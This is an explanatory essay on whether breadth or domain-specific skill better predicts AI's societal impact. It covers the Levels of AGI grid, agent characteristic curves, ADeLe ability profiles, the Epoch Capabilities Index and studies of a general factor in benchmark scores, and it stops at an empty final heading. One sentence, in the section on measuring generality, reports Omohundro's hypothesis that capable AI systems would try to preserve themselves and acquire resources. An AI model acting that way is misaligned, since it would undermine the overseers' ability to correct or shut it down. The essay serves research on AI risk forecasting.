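# Whether general intelligence or narrow capability best predicts the societal impact of AI

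## What the question asks: capability, generality, autonomy and impact

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society depend on which property of AI systems the forecaster tracks. Some forecasters track how well systems perform in particular domains, such as biology, computer hacking or AI research itself. Others track how many kinds of task a single system can handle, partly because they think breadth could make a tool more like an independent actor. This choice matters in practice because lawmakers and companies writing safety policies have to base their requirements on something they can measure.

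AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It does this better than the best human scientists, but it does nothing else. By contrast, a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can draft letters, write software, translate, answer medical questions and do thousands of other tasks when given a few words of instruction, though it does some of them very well and others badly.

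If a forecaster could learn only one fact about each system before its release, the obvious choice for AlphaFold would be its accuracy at predicting protein structures. For the language model, accuracy on any one task reveals little, and the number of tasks it can do looks more informative, unless one of them is helping to build a weapon. Skill at that task might matter more than anything else. For either system, it might also be more useful to know who will use it and for what.

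### The terms

Capability is how well a system performs in a given domain, and up to what level of difficulty. Generality is how many different kinds of task a system can handle competently. Ordinary usage doesn't separate the two, and neither does the glossary of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which defines capabilities as both the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. But the question of which better predicts impact makes sense only if the two are kept separate. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example of each combination. A bad chess program is narrow and weak, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was narrow and strong. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was perhaps general and weak. Most of the argument is about the remaining combination, systems that are both general and strong.

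Both properties come in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 masters one task, such as a single game, one at level 3 works across domains that call for different cognitive abilities, and one at level 5 can do everything the human mind can. They argue that a reasonable forecast of a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. But they also caution, drawing on the economics of technology, that to transform an economy, a broad technology must also keep improving, spread widely and give rise to complementary inventions. They describe their grades in words, while other researchers have proposed formal measures that separate breadth from skill.

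A narrow system does one task or a few closely related tasks, such as ranking search results. A general-purpose model can be used for many kinds of tasks, whether or not it matches humans at them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal over many steps without human direction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of four systems show that autonomy does not simply rise with breadth. The profiles also include efficacy, which is a system's power to change its surroundings, weighted by how consequential those surroundings are, and goal complexity, which is how far it can break an aim into subgoals and balance them.

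| System | Autonomy (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) | Goal complexity (0–5) | Generality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four and less general than either language model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made these judgements in early 2025, and two other researchers might move a score by a point, but the ordering is hard to dispute. They also stress that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and surroundings its operators give it. Autonomy therefore depends partly on deployment, and someone who has tested only the bare model may not know how autonomous the deployed system is.

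Societal impact covers effects beyond a system's own users, whether on deaths, security, work, output, institutions or control of the future. For example, it is a societal impact if employers stop hiring graduates because chatbots do the work, but a student learning faster with a chatbot is a benefit to a user. Impact depends on more than ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, points out that a system of quite limited ability can become highly consequential if people deploy it widely or put it in a critical role.

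### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to classify AI systems by both capability and generality. It sorts systems into a grid, with rows for performance, the paper's word for capability, and columns for generality. Above the lowest levels, performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each cell that has one.

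| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
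| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

The general column has become outdated faster than the narrow one. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither tied the statement to a definition or a test. It cites results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

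Astra plainly belongs in the general column, in a row above "Emerging". How far above is harder to settle, because a general system's level is the minimum it reaches over *most* cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or set the share a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) begins to fill this gap with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities and a way of testing systems across it.

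Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has only two categories for generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of similar schemes, also records this criticism. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival ways of judging claims about AGI, rates the grid highly for treating breadth as an explicit axis and for being clear about the role of autonomy. It marks the grid down because the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully, and because there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests.

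The more serious problem for forecasters is that a single overall level hides a system's strongest skills. A system can be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Morris and colleagues recognized this and warned that a system that acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning might be dangerous. AI's strongest areas also change. In 2023 Morris and colleagues named mathematics as one of the weak points of language models, but Bengio and colleagues report that two years later leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

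Morris and colleagues make one forecast alongside their grid of performance and generality, which is that "Competent AGI" may bring rapid societal change once someone builds it. They therefore expect this change to come from middling professional skill across most tasks rather than superhuman skill at one, which some narrow systems had already reached. They treat autonomy separately, on a scale from a human who does everything to an AI that acts alone. Progress in performance and generality makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users decide how much to grant.

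### Why a general-purpose model is less than AGI

General-purpose AI and AGI are easy to confuse because their names are similar. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept" than AGI, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that several existing systems already qualify as general-purpose. On the grid, a model needs only breadth to count as general-purpose, but it must also reach human-level performance to count as AGI.

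A system needs only modest breadth to count as general-purpose. Both the 2025 report and its 2026 successor class AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein predictor, as general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues do so because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them. These tasks all lie within structural biology, and most people would call a system limited to them a specialist system. The protein predictor and the chatbot in the opening contrast therefore differ in degree, and a rule for "general-purpose" systems may cover more, or fewer, systems than its drafters intended. The 2025 report excludes narrow AI from its scope but grants that narrow AI can pose significant risks, including biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice.

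AGI is the more troublesome term. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that it names a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did no harm while AGI seemed distant, because all of these ideas were clearly different from the narrow systems of the day. But AI's abilities have advanced unevenly, so a system can now meet one definition years before another, and serious people disagree about whether AGI already exists or is a decade away. Toner advises anyone predicting a sharp change to name the specific milestone and explain why it would cause that change. Her examples of milestones include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

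Some definitions of advanced AI are unhelpful for predicting its impact because they build in the answer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This combines breadth, skill and autonomy, so the arrival of AGI wouldn't reveal which of them had caused any impact that followed. "Transformative AI", a term Todd credits to Holden Karnofsky, means AI that causes change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd notes that this usefully allows for systems that transform the world without being very general, but the term can't help forecast AI's effects because it is defined by them.

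### What it means to predict impact

Saying that a property predicts impact can mean that it forecasts average effects, such as how much output, wages or crime will change once many people use a system in ordinary ways. It can also mean that it forecasts the worst case, which may depend on what one group could do with the system's most dangerous skill, however rarely anyone uses it. A property that predicts one well can be useless for predicting the other.

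A measure can predict impact without identifying its cause. Suppose every model good at hacking were also good at most other things. A score for breadth would then forecast cyberattacks quite well, even if hacking skill did all the damage. The forecast would fail once a developer removed that skill from a broad model. Until then, a forecaster could still use the score, but a regulator trying to prevent attacks would need to know the cause, because restricting breadth would be restricting the wrong thing.

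No property of an AI system alone is likely to predict its impact perfectly. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a research workshop, better test scores lead to harm only through chains of events that involve particular people, targets and circumstances, and the factors that drive cyberattack risk vary by scenario. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The question is which property explains the most about impact, and the answer may differ for average effects, worst cases and causes.

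### Four positions

Most views in the debate fall near one of four positions. A person might hold more than one, for example accepting one for AI's effect on terrorism and another for its effect on employment.

- Skill in one dangerous domain is enough. A system that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid can do great harm whatever else it can or cannot do, so the score to watch is the one in that domain.
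- Breadth is decisive. Todd holds that AI with narrower abilities than a human's will remain a tool, whereas AI that can do almost everything a human can could act as an independent agent. The thing to watch is then how much is left that only people can do.
- The combination with autonomy is decisive. Skill and breadth become most dangerous in a system that can pursue goals without supervision, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre accordingly places the greatest danger where high autonomy, generality and intelligence meet.  Someone who holds this view watches for all of them in the same system.
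- Neither matters as much as how society adopts the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, deny that AGI would mark a break in AI's effects, which they expect to depend on diffusion, the long process by which people and organisations put a technology to use.

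## How generality can be measured apart from capability

Testing these positions against each other requires measuring capability and generality separately, and grades such as "narrow" and "general" are too coarse for that. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposes a way to calculate both from a single graph of test results. It is a position paper that offers definitions and a toy example. It has no data on AI systems in real use, and its only measured curve is from a simple learning program in an experiment published in 2011.

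### The agent characteristic curve

The graph is called an agent characteristic curve. It comes from item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to account for how hard each question is. To draw the curve, a tester gives every task a difficulty score, then plots the share of tasks the agent solves at each difficulty. The curve usually starts high and falls as the tasks get harder.

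Capability is the area under the curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5. The area is more stable than an average score. Adding a thousand impossible tasks to a test drags any agent's average towards zero but doesn't change the area, because the curve was already at zero at those difficulties. The learning program from 2011 had an average of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32.

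Generality is how steeply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get harder. When two agents have similar areas under their curves, the one with the steeper fall must start falling at a higher difficulty, so it solves nearly every task easier than that. The other agent fails some easy tasks and makes up for them by solving some hard ones.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo add a third factor, control, meaning how reliable and deliberate an agent's behaviour is, rather than how well people can control it. They calculate it by subtracting the entropy (unpredictability) of the states the agent visits from the maximum possible entropy. On a grid of 16 cells, for example, the maximum is 4 bits. An agent that wanders evenly over the whole grid has an entropy of 4 and a control of 0, while one that divides its time equally among four cells has an entropy of 2 and a control of 2.

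In their toy example, an agent moves through a grid one cell at a time and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some cells are pits that the agent cannot leave. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random would reach the goal, so a grid that a random walker solves 30% of the time has a difficulty of 0.7. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. It is specialised if it succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because the goal was usually there in training.

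Risk in this world is the probability of falling into a pit. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, because an agent that strays less from a successful path has fewer chances to fall in. However, they average control only over the grids that the agent usually solves. On all the other grids, an agent could walk into the same pit on each attempt without lowering its control score.

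They expect more capable and more general systems to be riskier, partly because of Omohundro's hypothesis that such systems would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources. But they also note that if an agent becomes more general while its capability stays the same, it gets worse at the hardest tasks, which may be the most dangerous ones.

### Two agents with the same capability

Suppose there are two equally large domains, chemistry and computing. Agent A solves every task in both domains up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Agent B solves every chemistry task up to difficulty 10 and no computing tasks. If we plot the percentage of tasks solved at each difficulty, A's curve stays at 100% until difficulty 5 and then drops to zero, while B's stays at 50% until difficulty 10 and then drops to zero. The area under each curve is 5, so the agents are equally capable, but A is more general.

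Now suppose that one kind of harm requires a single chemistry task of difficulty 8, so only B can cause it. Another kind requires a chain of difficulty-4 tasks, some in chemistry and some in computing. Only A can cause that one, because B fails at the first computing step. Ranking the agents by generality puts A first, which is correct only for the second harm. Ranking them by the hardest task they can do puts B first, which is correct only for the first. Which property predicts harm depends on how hard the hardest step is and how many domains the steps come from.

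Real agents often succeed at a task only some of the time. An agent that solves 90% of difficulty-4 tasks will complete a chain of ten only about 35% of the time, if its failures are independent and it cannot retry. Some evidence also suggests that scores on separate tasks are imperfect predictors of performance on chains. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) compared 15 models' benchmark scores with their performance while carrying out tasks. The benchmark scores helped to predict every category of performance, even for model families left out of the fitting, but the two sets of scores ranked the models differently.

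A and B have equal capability only because the example makes it so. A developer with a fixed budget might be able to afford a much stronger specialist than generalist, or the reverse. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, explored this in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He imagined three skills, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and defined a system's power as the product of its scores. This formula favours balance, because a low score in any skill drags down the whole product. He then supposed that three systems would take equal effort to build:

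| Skill profile | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

The specialist wins even under a formula that favours generalists. Armstrong concluded that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general ability but an overwhelming advantage in one skill.

The result depends on how much effort a specialist is assumed to take. If the same effort produced a specialist with a score of only 30 in its best skill, its power would be 750, less than the balanced system's. Armstrong also assumed that developers could not easily combine specialists. In his example, combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5), which has less power than either specialist alone. A perfect combination would yield (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. He gave no evidence for these numbers except to say that they did not seem impossible, and he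 still thought general intelligence was the most worrying. One commenter replied that a purely narrow tool already becomes this kind of specialist when a person uses it, because the person supplies the general ability.

### From steepness to spread

B's curve also shows why steepness is awkward to calculate. It is flat for most of its length and then drops vertically at difficulty 10, so it has no single slope. Curves from real tests are often jagged as well. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore replaced slope with a quantity they call spread. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, the definitions are:

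- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh
- generality: 1/S

M is larger when more of an agent's successes come on hard tasks. For A, M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. For B, M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2.

This paper has data on people, animals and fairly simple AI systems. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to work out the missing letters in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones that followed a different rule. Across 13 comparisons of this kind, the correlation between capability and generality ranged from −0.32 to 0.92. Capability and generality therefore do not always rise together, at least within one type of test.

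The correlation depends heavily on the choice of difficulty scale, though. It was lowest for 419 programs that classified iris flowers, with difficulty defined by how many of a flower's closest matches belonged to other species. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined difficulty differently for the same task, the correlation became slightly positive. Choosing a scale is even harder when comparing chemistry with computing, because there is no obvious way to decide when two tasks in different fields are equally difficult.

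### Evenness is not variety

Steepness and spread measure how evenly an agent succeeds at tasks of similar difficulty. They do not measure how many domains it covers, a limitation Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge in their own measure. A chess program tested only on chess problems could have a perfect step-shaped curve, and so the highest possible generality, even if it could do nothing else.

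Including many domains in the test does not fully solve the problem. Suppose there are ten equally large domains. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 in nine of them has a capability of 9, while an agent that does this in only one has a capability of 1. Both have a spread of 3, so the formula gives them the same generality score. This is a serious defect for forecasting, because most people who say breadth matters mean the number of different things a system can do.

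The curve also doesn't show why an agent fails. An agent that got a random half of all chemistry and computing tasks right would have the same curve as B. If that agent could keep trying, it might eventually cause either of the two harms, whereas B could never do any computing.

One advantage of the measure is that it can reveal a gap without a list of domains drawn up in advance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents with the same average score on six tests. The first looks more general because it does moderately well on every test, while the second fails two completely. But the tests the second agent fails are the hard ones, whereas the first misses questions at every level of difficulty, including every question of a particular type.

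In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) apply the same idea to large language models. They argue that researchers should evaluate models by their generality rather than by tests of "intelligence", which they regard as a poor guide to practical usefulness. Their first definition of generality is a model's expected success over a specified distribution of tasks. This is helpful because the tester must state which tasks count and how much. A forecaster interested in employment could weight tasks by how many people do them for a living. But the measure is an average, so it again mixes skill with breadth. If tasks are spread evenly over difficulties 0 to 10, both A and B score 50%.

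Dhar and colleagues themselves argue that an average is not enough, and they define generality as 1/spread. They credit this definition to the 2021 paper, but their formula for spread is different. It measures how widely the difficulties of the tasks an agent solves scatter around their average, which penalises an agent for succeeding at hard tasks. The problem is clear with a third agent, C, that solves everything up to difficulty 10 in both domains.

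| Measure | A: both domains, up to 5 | B: one domain, up to 10 | C: both domains, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (area) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average success, difficulties 0–10 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Generality, 2021 formula | Infinite | 0.20 | Infinite |
| Generality, 2025 formula | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

C is the least general of the three under the 2025 formula, even though it can do everything that A and B can do. The 2021 formula is better. Dhar and colleagues' more useful contribution is about how to sample tasks. Part of the error in estimating a model's performance on new tasks shrinks only as the number of different tasks grows, so asking more questions of the same kind cannot make up for a narrow test.

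### Ability profiles

Another approach is to measure many abilities separately instead of giving generality a single number. The most developed version is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) described in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Most of its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, or knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences. Two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person.

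Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, use written rubrics to rate how much of each ability 16,108 test questions demand, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. For each ability, they then drew a characteristic curve using only the questions on which that ability was the main demand. A model's score is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. The score does not depend on which other models are in the study, unlike the results of factor analysis, which looks for patterns across a group of models.

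A forecaster can then compare a model's abilities with a task's demands. In an example from the paper, a system with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. If the two invented agents were scored on chemistry and computing, A would be (5, 5) and B would be (10, 0). Only B could then cause the first harm, which demands (8, 0), and only A could cause the second, which demands (4, 4). The forecaster can work this out without deciding whether capability or generality matters more in the abstract.

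Profiles also predict results fairly well. Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to train a separate predictor for each of 15 models. The ADeLe Team reports the probability that a predictor rates a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. The lowest figure among the 15 models on unfamiliar tasks was 0.73. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks, which is closer to the result for familiar ones.

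But these predictions are about test questions, not effects on society. ADeLe has no scale for hacking or for making a pathogen, so someone would have to break an attack into steps and rate the demands of each. Its questions are all text, with no long tasks that require a system to act and recover from mistakes. The 15 models are also old now. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* extends the profiles to 21 models, but it has to extrapolate some scores beyond the hardest rated level.

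It is also unclear whether a 4 on one scale is as impressive as a 4 on another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to fix this by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question and converting that share into a logarithmic level. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten could answer would be at level 1, and one that one in a thousand could answer would be at level 3. This would make levels comparable across fields, although the estimates rely on a language model's adjustments to data from much smaller groups.

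Even with comparable scales, someone would have to decide how much each ability counts to turn a profile back into one score for breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, not a unified capacity that a system has more or less of. This is a philosophical reason to doubt that there is a right way to weight the abilities. The paper also predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with surprising errors inside a single domain. If so, even a separate score for each domain would hide some dangerous strengths.

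The capability profiles of existing systems may not differ enough in shape to show whether generality or overall capability matters more. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measured recent systems on eight abilities and found profiles that were broadly similar in shape but differed in overall level. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in almost every system, and planning actions was among the weakest. Forecasters who can study only systems like these will find few pairs like A and B, which have the same overall capability but very different breadth.

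## Whether one general score predicts skill in particular domains

If current systems are strong and weak in much the same areas, a forecaster may not need to measure every ability, because one overall score might show roughly how good a model is at chemistry, coding or anything else. If that score also predicted skill at hacking or biology, it would give early warning of dangerous skills. Otherwise, someone would have to test each of those skills separately.

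### The general factor

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Across AI models, scores on nearly every pair of benchmarks are positively correlated. For example, models that do well on science questions also tend to do well at programming.

Principal component analysis is a way of summarising the table. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, a number that measures how much variation it captures. The first component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues:

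share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)

If the scores are standardised, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. With four uncorrelated benchmarks, every eigenvalue would be 1, so the first component's share of the total variance would be 25%. If every pair of the four had a correlation of 0.9, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, and the share would be 92.5%. When one component has a large share and gives positive weight to every benchmark, researchers call it a general factor. Some studies instead use factor analysis, which excludes the variation specific to each benchmark and reports a share of the variation the benchmarks have in common, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

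The idea of a general score comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying "general intelligence", or g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity that drives performance on every test or just a convenient summary of many overlapping abilities.

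The share is often higher for AI models, partly because companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, whereas people who take intelligence tests come from a natural population. As Krakauer points out, a table that mixes old and new models will have strong correlations simply because early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Any of these could produce a general factor even if the models had no general ability.

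### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would not work well because most models have taken only some of the tests, and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead uses item response theory, the exam designers' method behind the agent characteristic curve. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, much as chess sites give ratings to both players and puzzles. The formula is:

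predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the predicted score rises as capability passes the difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 88%. The second ten-point gain adds less than the first because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

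Slopes differ a lot between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model's ECI has to rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same gain on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

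Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A narrow system such as AlphaFold couldn't take most of the tests. The index is therefore useful for comparing broad systems, but it can't show whether a broad system is more dangerous than a narrow one.

Epoch also publishes versions of the index for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the maths version, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their maths scores alone. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. This model is as good at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse at other things. On a maths benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, it should score 73%, compared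 with the 62% predicted from its general ECI.

The gap between the two scores shows how specialised a model is compared with other models. It doesn't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at coding, because Epoch scales every version of the index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The maths and software scores also agree with the general score partly because Epoch calculates them from some of the same benchmarks. Some of these scores are noisy because Epoch requires only two benchmarks in a domain.

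The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so it can indicate hacking skill only if that skill rises along with the abilities the index does measure. Epoch therefore treated cybersecurity differently, adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitting the statistical model before calculating the Cyber ECI. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general score.

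### How much a single score leaves out

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore only a slightly better guide to its rank on another when both are in the same category.

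A correlation of 0.68 means that a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for about 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation in rank on the other, leaving more than half unexplained. Even this may overstate the relationship, because some benchmarks include models released many years apart, and a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five models.

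A score that combines many benchmarks should predict better than any one of them, since the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variance in scores and had positive weights on every benchmark. The second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was only borderline significant, but models that ranked high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer and bad at vision and very hard maths. The top five were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

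This analysis covered a wide mix of tests, including video and computer use, which may be why the first component's share was lower than in most other studies. Epoch also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, so the exact share is uncertain.

The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models and divided them into periods by release date. He then analysed the models that had taken four common tests of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and programming:

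| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies all used the same method until early 2024, building larger models and training them on more data. Their methods then diverged, and some models began to reason at length before answering.

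The fall to 64% is weak evidence, because four models are too few to establish a pattern across four tests. When Krakauer added models to a single pool in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%. He also tested the second component against random data, and it was not significant in any of the seven analyses he could run. The decline may also have occurred because leading models had come close to full marks on some older tests. The remaining differences between them would then be small and noisy, which would weaken the correlations even if the models' abilities had not diverged. A decline is somewhat better supported when a fifth test, of graduate-level science, is added. The share then fell from 92% in the 2023–24 period to 77% in mid-2024, with seven models in each.

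Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills off against others. When he removed the first component from the five-test data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. But removing that component would produce a similar result even without trade-offs. It weights the five tests almost equally, so the scores left after removing it must roughly cancel out, which gives an average correlation of around −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school maths with programming (0.53), which suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills.

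*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a larger test, with hypotheses fixed before the analysis. It uses a public leaderboard from July 2026 with scores for 421 model configurations across 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

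| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | Supported: 74.5% |
| That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variation, more than for any other factor | Supported: 50.5% |
| Adjusting for release date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | Not supported: 14.9 points |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | A separate factor remains after the date adjustment | Not supported |
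| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A reliable improvement overall and on most of the four benchmarks | Supported, but only with some prediction methods |

To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A single index, the average of those 11 scores, explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, and the result for the fourth was uncertain.

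The advantage appeared with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also helped predict the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the gain was not limited to tests of paid work. When one economic benchmark was hidden, the other three were still available to help predict it. Hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

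One hypothesis failed narrowly, with a fall of 14.9 points against a threshold of 15. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so it is unclear from this sample whether there was any fall at all. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the fall was 24.1 points. In the test of another failed hypothesis, the economic benchmarks separated from the others when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, but the rule chosen in advance allowed only one.

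A forecaster can therefore predict roughly how well a model will do on tests of office work from its average score on other tests. That average leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. This is more of a problem for forecasting worst cases, because an average, like an overall level on the Levels of AGI grid, can hide a model's strongest skill.

### Model size and release date

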